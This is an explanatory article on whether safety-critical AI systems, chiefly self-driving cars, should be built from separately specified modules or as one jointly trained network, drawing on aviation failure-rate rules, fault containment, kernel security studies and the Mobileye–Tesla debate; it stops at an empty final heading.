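# Choosing modular or monolithic architectures for safety-critical AI systems

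## What the choice is and what safety-critical means

Engineers who put artificial intelligence (AI) into a car, an aircraft or a chemical plant must decide early how to divide the system's work. They can build the system from separate parts, each with its own specification, and connect them through agreed interfaces, or they can train one model that takes in sensor readings and outputs the action. The choice affects how the system fails and how people can test or repair it, so it matters most where a failure can kill.

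Some designers favor separate parts, some favor a single learned model, and others combine a learned core with an independent checker, a separate component that tests each proposed action and can block or replace it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses this kind of hybrid. Another proposal, for general-purpose AI, is to replace one broad agent with a set of services that each take on only bounded tasks, meaning tasks with a defined result and fixed limits on time and resources. The software industry calls a product that combines several models and ordinary code a compound AI system. Many of the arguments come from companies that sell one of these designs.

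### One car, built twice

Suppose a team is building a car that only has to stay in its lane on a highway and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The team might use three modules. The detection module turns each camera image into a few numbers that give the position of the lane lines, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and how fast that gap is closing. The planning module uses these numbers to compute a path and a speed, for instance the speed that keeps the car two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The control module converts the path and speed into a steering angle and a command to the motor or brakes.

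A module is a part of a system that has its own specification and that engineers can test and replace separately. An interface is the agreed form in which one module passes information to another. A modular system consists of modules joined by specified interfaces. In the highway car, the interface between detection and planning might require the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres, ten times a second, with an error under two metres at any range up to 150 metres. An engineer can test a detector against that requirement with a parked lorry and a laser rangefinder, without a planner. If another supplier offers a better detector that meets the same requirement, engineers can switch to it without changing the planner. The list of numbers that the detector passes to the planner is an intermediate representation, a readable description of the situation that the system produces between input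 and action.

Modular systems can include machine learning. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a design called direct perception, in which a learned network uses the camera image to estimate quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, and separate planning and control algorithms use those estimates. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, report that current driving software is still mostly modular, but that more and more of the modules are learned models.

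A monolithic system has no internal boundary at which engineers could specify and test its parts separately. Today it is usually one learned model. The standard modern example comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, where Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a convolutional network (a type of neural network suited to images) to map the pixels from one front-facing camera directly to a steering command. The only training signal was the human driver's steering angle, with no labelled lane markings. The designers of the network, later called PilotNet, meant the last few of its nine layers to act as a controller, but according to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), no hard boundary separates those layers from the ones that pick out features of the road. PilotNet only steers, so a single network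 that drove the whole car would also have to output acceleration and braking.

Suppose a modular car and a single-network car both brake too late behind a lorry. An engineer can see from the modular car's log that the detector measured the gap as 60 metres when it was 40, so the detection module is at fault. The single-network car may have no distance estimate for the engineer to check.

### How rare a deadly failure has to be

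A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the term more narrowly. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that the systems of large aircraft are safe, defines a function as safety-critical if its failure when it is needed would result in a catastrophe. The circular also grades failures by their effect, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be.

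| Severity | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Roughly, no more than once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
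| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 60,000 hours before retirement, accumulates only 60 million hours. A failure exactly at the catastrophic limit has about a 6 per cent chance of ever happening to that fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of the same band, a failure that nobody expects during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. The circular does not govern cars, but for comparison, the highway car would travel 100 billion kilometres in a billion hours at 100 kilometres an hour.

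The figure comes from fairly rough estimates. In the 1960s the British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It has kept the values because service experience under them has been acceptable, but it warns that meeting the number alone does not prove compliance.

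The figures apply only to hazards that can be controlled statistically, such as a component that wears out at a known rate. The FAA classes mistakes in requirements or design separately, as errors, and accepts disciplined development methods as a way to minimise them when a system is too complex to test exhaustively. When a neural network misreads an unusual trailer, the fault seems closer to a design error than to a broken part, because its behaviour follows from its training. The network's makers cannot derive a rate for such faults from a table of component reliabilities.

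### Containing a failure

The regulation behind the circular, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised, also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. With narrow exceptions, designers must assume that any one component will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives.

Fault containment means keeping a failure in one part from causing failures in others. In the modular highway car, the planning module can contain a detector fault at the interface by checking whether each reading is plausible. A vehicle 60 metres ahead cannot be 10 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, so the planner discards that reading and slows down until it has a better one. Aircraft designers contain faults by physically separating equipment and partitioning software, including in integrated avionics, where several functions share one computer.

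Containment and backups both depend on parts failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly separate parts at once. Suppose a main system and its backup each have a probability *p* = 10⁻⁵ of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability *p*² = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the catastrophic limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, the joint probability is roughly 0.01 × *p* = 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher and a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

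Low sun shining into the highway car's only camera can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several components fail. The detection module and any checker that uses the same images can both fail, even if the engineers separated the software cleanly.

### The conditions and the argument

Any claim that the highway car is safe holds only for certain conditions. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as divided highways in daylight, without snow, below 120 kilometres an hour. Mission scope is a broader term that covers the range of tasks and conditions a system must handle. A car that must also leave the highway and cross a town has a wider mission scope, so it needs a wider operational design domain.

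A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the modular car, engineers can argue that the detector meets its specification, the planner chooses safe speeds for any reading within that specification, and the controller carries out the plan. For the single network, most of the evidence has to come from the behaviour of the complete car. Ullrich and colleagues see a practical advantage in fixed interfaces, because engineers can assure one service on its own and later update it without assuring the entire system again. They think this reaches its limits once modules depend on each other in circles, as when the car's plan depends on a forecast of what other drivers will do and that forecast depends on the plan.

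### Boundaries and training are separate questions

End-to-end training means training all of a system's learned parts together on the final output, whether or not the system has visible internal stages. Writers often treat "modular" and "end-to-end" as mutually exclusive, which confuses whether a system has internal boundaries with whether engineers train its learned parts together. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), for example, depicts a modular architecture as several interconnected modules and an end-to-end architecture as a single learned module that replaces them.

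Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. Many systems now called end-to-end keep structured descriptions of the scene inside them. On this account, they are end-to-end because their representations and training objectives all serve the final driving behaviour. Whether a system keeps structured descriptions and whether all of it serves the final behaviour are therefore separate questions, which gives four possible designs.

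| | Engineers train the learned parts separately | Engineers train the learned parts together |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal boundaries** | The highway car with its own detection, planning and control modules | UniAD |
| **No internal boundaries** | A steering network on top of a frozen photo-labelling network | PilotNet |

The top left is the older practice in driving. According to *ALN-P3* (2025), developers traditionally trained and optimised perception, prediction and planning separately. PilotNet, at the bottom right, is what most people picture when they hear "end-to-end".

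The bottom left is less familiar but easy to construct. An engineer could freeze a network trained to label photographs, then train a small second network to steer from the first one's internal activations. The two rounds of training have different goals, but the first network passes the second a long list of numbers with no agreed meaning, so nobody can write a specification for judging whether the first network is good enough to drive with.

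UniAD, a research system from 2023, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning within one network. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that the stages pass information through "task queries" (learned vectors rather than plain measurements) and that optimising the stages jointly lets the earlier ones serve the final plan. It also notes that UniAD's evaluation was open-loop only, meaning that researchers scored its planned paths against recorded drives without using them to control a car.

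It is debatable whether the boundaries in such a system still deserve the name. The highway car shows why. If engineers train the detector alone, they minimise its error in measuring distance. If they train detector and planner together, they minimise something like

total error = driving error + λ × distance error,

where λ is a weight that they choose. With λ at zero, nothing ties the detector's output to real metres. The detector may drift towards reporting 55 metres when the gap is 60, because the planner happens to brake more smoothly that way. The driving improves and the number stops being a distance. A large λ keeps the number honest but gives up some of the gain from joint training.

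*A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) takes the strict view that end-to-end training makes it impossible to separate modules cleanly. Guan and colleagues, writing five years later about systems with much more internal structure, would not call it impossible. UniAD probably falls between these two views. Its detection stage meets half of the definition of a module, because engineers can read and score its output but cannot expect to swap in another supplier's detector without retraining the stages that rely on it.

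### Both designs were on the road by 1989

A single neural network was steering a vehicle by 1989, although commentary on self-driving cars sometimes presents single networks as the new approach and modules as the old one. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser image from a laser range finder. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing a direction from sharp left to sharp right. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second.

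Another group at the university had a conventional image-processing system that drove the same course with similar accuracy at one metre per second. Pomerleau attributed part of the speed gap to hardware, since his network was not yet running on the faster computer that the other group used. He also pointed out that his network had trained in half an hour, while the conventional system had taken many months to develop and tune.

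The network's internal features depended on its training images. When trained on roads of one fixed width, its hidden units became filters for whole roads in particular positions, while training on roads of varying width led a typical unit to detect a single road edge. No engineer had specified either arrangement, which makes the network a small example of monolithic design.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) lists ALVINN among PilotNet's forerunners and says it learned from a human driver's steering. That is true of a later version, which *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports could learn from a person at the wheel in under five minutes. In the 1989 paper, Pomerleau was still planning to train the network this way, and he foresaw that a network shown only good driving would have no examples of how to return to the centre of the road after a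 mistake. A quarter of a century later, NVIDIA's team dealt with the same problem by mounting extra cameras to the left and right of the centre one and pairing their off-centre views with steering commands that would bring the car back.

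## The case for separate modules

The two classic papers in favour of separate modules were published in 1962 and 1972. Both came from Carnegie Mellon, the university where ALVINN steered its van across the campus in 1989. In driving, the most persistent advocate of the idea today is Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software to car makers and sells a self-driving system based partly on separate modules.

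### Parts that interact weakly

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he was working on.

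Suppose the phone has a 1 in 100 chance of ringing while either man adds a part. Tempus completes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000 attempts. Hora completes a ten-part subassembly 9 times in 10. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. That is somewhat too high, because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, even the ones Hora finishes. The exact expected count is about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio closer to 2,000, which is still easily large enough to support the argument.

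For safety, near-decomposability is a more useful idea in the paper than the parable, which is about assembly. A system is nearly decomposable when the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. Simon's example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature has evened out across the whole building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

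The highway car partly has this structure. Its detector makes millions of calculations on each image but passes the planner only a handful of numbers. Simon thought many natural systems were nearly decomposable, but he stressed that very few conceivable ones are, and he claimed only "relevance" for his theory outside the fields it came from. Engineers therefore have to check for near decomposability in each task. A car keeping its lane on a quiet highway probably comes close, but a car merging into dense traffic is further off because its plan and the other drivers' movements depend on each other.

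### What a module should hide

Simon's idea leaves open where an engineer should divide a system. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text. The first division followed the steps of the work, with modules for input, rearranging the words, sorting and output, plus one to run them in order. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the rest. A later decision not to keep every line in memory would require changes to every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas therefore advised designers to list the difficult decisions and those likely to change, and to build a module around each.

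He also wrote that it is "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart. That criticism applies to self-driving cars divided into detection, planning and control, because those modules follow the steps of a flowchart. The highway car passes his test in one respect, because its interface gives distances in metres and so hides the choice of sensor. The team can replace a camera with radar without changing the planner. But if the car must also obey a police officer's hand signals, the detector, the interface and the planner all have to change.

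Critics of modular design object that it only moves complexity into the interfaces. Parnas gave them some support by observing that the programs most often cited as problem systems were already highly modular. In his first design, the interfaces were shared table formats that the programming groups had to work out jointly, and nobody could understand the output module without knowing how three others worked. In the second, the interfaces were little more than the names of functions and the types of their inputs. On his account, the objection applies only to systems that are divided badly. However, his evidence was a program that a good programmer could finish in a week or two, and he called it a subjective judgement that the second design was easier to understand. One of the main disputes with advocates of a single network is whether driving allows an equally narrow interface without losing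 information that the planner needs.

The objection also applies to a single network. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, argued in *Autonomous decisions* that end-to-end training moves the connecting code out of the car and into the preparation of training data. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove recordings of this before its network could learn to stop. The code that selects the recordings can also have bugs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that these are harder to find than bugs in the car's own software, for which established methods exist.

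### Containing faults, and a count of Linux flaws

The argument from fault containment has the most quantitative support, although the figures come from operating systems. It assumes that large programs always contain faults. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) estimates that the Linux kernel, with 26 million lines, has about 13,000 faults, based on an optimistic rate of one per 2,000 lines. The argument also assumes that a boundary can stop a fault in one part from altering another, and that any critical function depends on only a few parts. If these assumptions hold, most faults never reach the critical function.

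A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Linux runs most of its services inside the kernel, including device drivers and file storage, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one service can take over the machine. A microkernel contains only the code that must have full control. The other services run as separate programs, each with access only to what it needs. Heiser's group developed a microkernel called seL4 with about 10,000 lines of code, few enough to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

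Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux flaws that a public catalogue listed as critical in late 2017 (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10). They imagined an operating system that had all of Linux's functions but ran on seL4, hosting a bug-free, security-critical application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. For each flaw, they asked how far an attacker could still harm that application. Two of them judged each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws came with too little information to classify.

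| Effect of the small-kernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by separation alone | 33 | 29% |
| Removed if the kernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but an attacker could still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A flaw in a wireless USB driver is typical of the first row. On Linux, an attacker could use it to run code with full kernel privileges, but on the imagined system the attacker would control little more than the driver. A flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver belongs in the last row. The driver needed a shared data line to work, and an attacker could use that line to rewrite the firmware that runs before any kernel starts.

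The paper's main finding is that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical. Separation alone would remove only 29 per cent outright, and flaws in the largest group in the table would still expose some data.

The study gives good evidence that separation would have blocked particular attacks, because the authors published a verdict on every flaw and a sceptical reader can check each one. It is weaker as a measurement. Nobody built the imagined system, so the authors counted the flaws it would remove but none that it would introduce, for instance in the messages between its services. The authors judged the flaws themselves, one of them leads work on seL4, and they did not report how often the first two judges disagreed. Their stated uncertainty of about nine percentage points reflects the limited number of flaws, not errors of judgement. They also assumed an application designed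 to distrust the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files, and conceded that most existing applications are not like that. The study does not justify the tone of *Microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, in which he called the monolithic design "fundamentally and irreparably broken" for security.

Experience with microkernels is encouraging but mixed. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that safety-critical systems generally use small kernels, and that the car maker NIO has sold electric cars with seL4 since 2024. He also acknowledges critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels. Microkernels seem to add little computing time. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate of roughly 4 per cent for a heavily loaded system.

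The result may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, Linux is monolithic in the operating-system sense because its services share one privileged space, but programmers can still specify and test many of its parts separately. The study therefore compares systems whose parts are isolated with systems whose parts are not, and a single learned network has no such parts to isolate. Second, isolation stops only improper interference, such as a faulty detector overwriting the planner's memory. It does not stop a detector from steadily reporting the wrong distance in the correct format, and the planner's plausibility check would miss that error too, because it catches only sudden jumps.

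### Testing, replacing and calculating

The modular car's safety case, which reasons from the parts to the whole, also needs the specifications to fit together. In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) made this kind of argument for a six-module model of a company's refund department. They showed that the department records every claim it receives, assigns a staff member to it, keeps someone assigned even if colleagues swap, and then approves or rejects the claim. The last two modules inform the customer. Chaining the results proves that every claim ends in approval or rejection.

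The second step needs an idle member of staff, so the proof also depends on the rest of the department freeing one up. Engineers who specify modules one at a time can easily miss an assumption like that. The example has no learned parts, and Fettke and Reisig describe the full theory as future work. In the highway car, engineers would normally support the claim that the detector stays within two metres by testing it on many images. The first step of the safety argument would then be a statistical estimate, however rigorous the later steps are.

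Splitting a system can also make proofs cheaper. According to Heiser, the effort of verifying software grows with the square of the size of its specification. A single block with a specification of size *n* costs an amount proportional to *n*². Dividing it into *k* equal modules reduces that to

*k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*,

so ten modules would cost a tenth as much. Heiser calls this "highly optimistic", because the separate specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. If they are longer in total by a factor *g*, the cost is *g*²*n*²/*k*, and the saving disappears once *g* exceeds √*k*. For ten modules that is about 3.2. This gives one way to measure the complaint about interfaces, at least for verification: ten modules still pay off if describing their connections doubles the total specification, but not if it quadruples it. The seL4 kernel itself has little internal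 modularity, because its functions depend heavily on one another. Its developers could verify it because it is small.

The case for replacing one part at a time assumes that a local change has only local effects. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) argued in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* that engineers must be able to fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the system worse overall. They called end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" for this reason. Their evidence was that the performance of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had, they said, declined as OpenAI tried to improve it, which is weak evidence about cars. Modules do not guarantee that a fix won't make the system worse, either. Suppose the highway car's old detector always slightly underestimated the gap, and engineers tuned the planner to compensate. A more accurate detector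 would meet the same specification, but the car would now brake later. A replacement is safe only if the specification covers everything about the old part that the other modules relied on.

Separate modules also allow exact calculation. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think a car should calculate whatever it can, as ChatGPT did when a user asked it to multiply 3,456 by 3,678 and it wrote a short program to get the answer. Once the brakes are on, the distance a car needs to stop is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 30 metres a second with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres, and there is no reason to make a network learn the formula from examples. Regulators can also adjust a written formula. In their 2023 article, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz asked how fast a car should pass a row of parked vehicles when a child might run out, and argued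 that society should have a say in the answer.

The formula still depends on its inputs. If ice reduces the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 225 metres to stop, but a planner that has not received that information will go on calculating 75 metres.

### Mobileye's argument from limited data

Mobileye's most distinctive argument borrows a standard idea from statistics, the bias-variance tradeoff. In their 2024 essay, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz divide the error of a learned system into two parts:

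total error = approximation error + generalization error.

Approximation error, or bias, is the error that remains even if engineers find the best model of the kind they have chosen. Generalization error, or variance, arises because they choose the model using limited data, so it may fit its training examples but do badly on new ones. Imposing more structure tends to increase approximation error and reduce generalization error.

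Suppose a ladder is sliding off the lorry ahead. The three-module highway car passes its planner only lane positions, a gap and a closing speed. None of those numbers describes a loose ladder, so no amount of training will teach the planner to react to one, a limitation called approximation error. A single network receives the whole image and could react, but it has to learn from examples of driving which patterns of pixels matter. If its training data include very few ladders, it may suffer from generalization error and learn the wrong response or none. Mobileye's executives claim that each subsystem needs exponentially less data than a single network would. They first made this argument mathematically in 2016.

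By this reasoning, more data should help the single network most, because data reduce generalization error but not approximation error. With enough data, the single network should perform better than separate modules. The dispute is therefore about how much data is enough when failures must be extremely rare. Mobileye's target with car makers is one failure in 10 million hours of driving. The executives admit that nobody knows how the rare cases are distributed, and they conclude only that relying on more data alone might be too risky.

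They also qualify the contrast by noting that a single network has approximation error too, because it must fit on the car's computer. An engineered system can reduce its own approximation error by adding a subsystem that bypasses the scene description, which might detect the ladder. They cite Waymo as proof that an engineered system's approximation error can be small enough for safe driving. However, Waymo's system is a hybrid, so its record is stronger evidence for engineered structure in general than for separately trained modules.

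The most important qualification is that a network trained end to end can have two outputs, one that controls the car and one that describes the scene. A tractor parked beside the road rarely affects how the car should drive, so a network trained only on control learns little about tractors until one blocks the lane. If engineers also train the network to list every vehicle in view, it learns from parked tractors too. The executives, who were guessing from outside as competitors, suspected that Tesla was already doing this, because its cars display their surroundings and it had bought 2,000 lidars (laser range sensors), presumably to check such descriptions.

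The two-output network weakens Mobileye's case for modules because it achieves much of the reduction in data without separate modules. However, as with UniAD, engineers cannot simply swap in another supplier's detector. The bias-variance argument seems to be a good reason to train a system to describe the scene, but Mobileye still needs the arguments about containment, testing and replacement to justify separate modules as well.

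### What Mobileye builds in 2026

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the system the company sells as a "blend" of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, in which engineers develop perception, planning and actuation independently. The system combines cameras, radar and lidar with a map built from data that customers' cars collect. Fixed rules encode basic safety principles so the system does not have to learn them.

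Mobileye has since added a layer of software for understanding social situations. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Shashua told investors about it in January 2026. One layer computes the car's path in real time and makes the fast, safety-critical decisions, while the new one reasons more slowly about context. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* gives the example of a school pickup zone, where children wait on the pavement and parents double-park. It adds that Mobileye relies heavily on simulation to train this kind of judgement. The split between the two layers resembles near-decomposability, at least in separating fast processes from slow ones.

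Mobileye, a leading advocate of modular AI, has not followed the kernel researchers' advice on the operating system beneath its driving software. Elektrobit (2026), an automotive software supplier, announced in February that the self-driving system Mobileye Drive would use its version of Linux, the operating system that Biggs and colleagues used as their example of flawed design. The inspection body TÜV Nord had assessed Elektrobit's version as a standalone component against two functional safety standards. Those standards chiefly concern malfunctions, while the kernel study counted security vulnerabilities, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

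Modules can also share hardware. Mobileye's Surround ADAS, a driver-assistance system, processes data from all its cameras and radars on a single chip, partly to reduce cost. A fault in that chip could make several modules fail at once (a common-cause failure), although the driver must still watch the road.

Mobileye's commercial interest in the argument is growing, because it plans to run its own robotaxi service. The Next Web's *Mobileye puts self driving tech in 230 million cars* notes that the service will compete with some of the customers that license Mobileye Drive. Benzinga's *Mobileye Global Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* gives 2027 as the launch date and reports that Shashua plans to step down as chief executive. In February 2026 Mobileye Drive was still in testing in Europe and North America, so Mobileye had to point to Waymo as an example of a driverless service already carrying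 passengers.

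## The case for one learned system

Tesla used to build its driving software much as Mobileye recommends, with separate modules for perception, planning and control. In 2023 it announced that a single neural network would replace them. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), said his engineers had liked modules because they were much easier to debug. He said the engineers abandoned modules because they could not express in code what people want from a driver, and because the interface between perception and planning lost critical information.

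Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to car makers, has held this position for longer. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, founded it in 2017 to replace the usual chain of hand-engineered components with one network. In *Telling Elon Musk ‘I told you so’ over Tesla’s autonomous-driving pivot* (Mollman, 2025), Kendall recalls that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not believe the idea would work when they met a couple of years before Tesla's switch. Both companies have a large financial stake in this approach. Tesla sells the software to its customers, and Wayve has raised more than $1 billion and expects Nissan to start using its system in 2027.

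### What the planner never sees

Suppose the highway car has left the highway and is passing a row of parked vans at dusk. The camera picks up a dark shape between two of them, and the detector estimates a 45 per cent chance that it is a pedestrian. The engineers set the detector to report only shapes that score above 50 per cent, so the planner receives the same empty list it would get on an empty street, and the car keeps its speed.

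That doubt should have changed the plan. If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow whenever the probability is above 1 in 10,000. Here the probability is 4,500 times that threshold. The car did the wrong thing even though both modules may have met their specifications.

Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10,000 would fill the list with shadows and litter bins, and the car would drive very slowly. Sending the probability along with each object is better but still incomplete, because two shapes at 45 per cent each could be two possible pedestrians or one pedestrian whose position is unclear, and the right manoeuvre may differ. To describe every combination of ten doubtful objects, the detector would need to pass 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 probabilities instead of ten. In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy conceded that engineers can technically pass probability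 distributions between modules, but he doubted that this works well in practice.

The general argument is short. Call the sensor data *x* and the detector's summary *z*. A planner that has *x* can always compute *z* from it, so

lowest expected cost using *x* ≤ lowest expected cost using *z*.

An ideal planner that receives a summary of the input can match one that receives the full input only if the summary keeps everything relevant to the decision. A real network has to learn from limited examples, and Mobileye's argument about generalization error applies to the gap between that network and an ideal planner.

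Some information never had a place in the interface between modules. In another talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) showed one Tesla waiting for a group of chickens, including a straggler, to cross a road, and another backing away from geese that were standing still and driving around them. He thinks the difference lies in cues such as how the birds move their legs. To use such cues, a modular car would need something like a chicken-leg detector, which an engineer would have had to think of in advance.

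Waymo, which disagrees with Tesla about much else, accepts this part of the argument. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the newsletter Understanding AI (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*) that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. The point is probably right, since a competitor with a different design concedes it.

### How the final action trains the first layer

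A single network avoids the problem by learning for itself what information to pass forward. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy's claim that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". A gradient measures how much the final error would change if one of the network's weights, its internal numbers, changed slightly.

Take a weight *w* in an early layer that sets how strongly the network responds when a pedestrian's shoulders turn towards the road. In one training image the shoulders are fully turned, which gives a signal *x* = 1. The early layer passes on *z* = *wx*, and a later layer brakes at *b* = 5*z*. With *w* at 0.2, the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The human driver in the recording braked at 3. If the error is *L* = ½(*b* − 3)², the chain rule from calculus gives

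d*L*/d*w* = d*L*/d*b* × d*b*/d*z* × d*z*/d*w* = (1 − 3) × 5 × 1 = −10.

The minus sign means that a larger *w* would reduce the error. Training moves the weight a small step in that direction, say 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. *w* becomes 0.3, and the car brakes at 1.5 the next time it sees the same image. Nobody labelled shoulders or decided that they matter. Over many examples, training moves every early weight towards values that improve the final action.

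If engineers train the detector separately, its error measures something like how accurately it draws a box around each pedestrian. Turned shoulders barely affect the box, so training does not increase *w*. Guan and colleagues criticise modular systems in general on the same grounds, because perception modules may improve on detection scores that have little to do with planning.

However, the calculation works just as well if *z* crosses a boundary between two modules, provided engineers train both together and let training determine what *z* represents. Understanding AI reports that Waymo trains its modules this way. So the gradient argument supports joint training and a learned interface, but not removing internal boundaries.

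### UniAD and its successors

UniAD, the 2023 research system with stages from detection through to planning, is the best-known academic case for joint training. It won the best paper award that year at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with networks that learn several tasks side by side from shared features. Sharing saves computation on the car's chips but can cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes the network worse at another. UniAD instead organises its earlier stages, including one that predicts which space will be occupied, around what the planner needs. Its designers told CVPR (2023) that they used "modularized end-to-end training", which makes UniAD harder to cite as evidence against modules.

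According to *AutoMoT* (2026), joint learning improves UniAD's plans by reducing the build-up of errors from stage to stage. The size of that gain on the road is unclear, because UniAD's designers tested its plans only against recorded drives. Guan and colleagues warn that a model can score well on such tests by guessing the path from the car's current motion while paying little attention to the cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (Li, 2024) raised this concern about the tests used for UniAD and most of its rivals.

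Later systems kept the joint training and changed what the network computes in between. Guan and colleagues place them roughly as follows.

| System | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 2023 | Represents lanes and vehicles as compact vectors, not dense grids |
| PARA-Drive | 2024 | Runs the tasks in parallel |
| DriveTransformer | 2025 | Uses a small number of task queries to reduce computation |
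| WoTE | 2025 | Predicts what would follow from each candidate path and scores it |
| SimLingo | 2025 | Trains language and driving actions together |

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, a descendant of UniAD that drops its expensive modules and hand-labelled 3D data. On recorded drives, UAD's planned paths led to a collision at the three-second mark 0.43 per cent of the time, against 0.71 per cent for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. When controlling a simulated car on long town routes, it scored 41 points higher than VAD. This is some of the better published evidence for the single-network side, since removing structure that people had chosen made the system faster and improved its scores. Both comparisons are with other jointly trained systems, though, so they don't show how any of these systems would fare against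 a well-built modular car.

*UniTeD* (2026) comes closer to the relevant comparison, testing separate perception and planning against a unified version on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real sensor recordings. It concludes that learning the two jointly eases the information bottleneck. The system also uses diffusion, a method that refines rough candidates in steps. Using diffusion for perception as well as planning added 0.7 points to a score already above 84 out of 100. A gain of that size is useful, but it falls well short of proving that separate modules severely limit performance.

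Both *AutoMoT* and *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describe UniAD and its immediate successors as still handling rare situations poorly. Researchers who introduce a new system have a reason to stress the faults of older ones, but their assessment seems inconsistent with the claim that end-to-end training handles rare events especially well.

### Puddles and the trouble with rules

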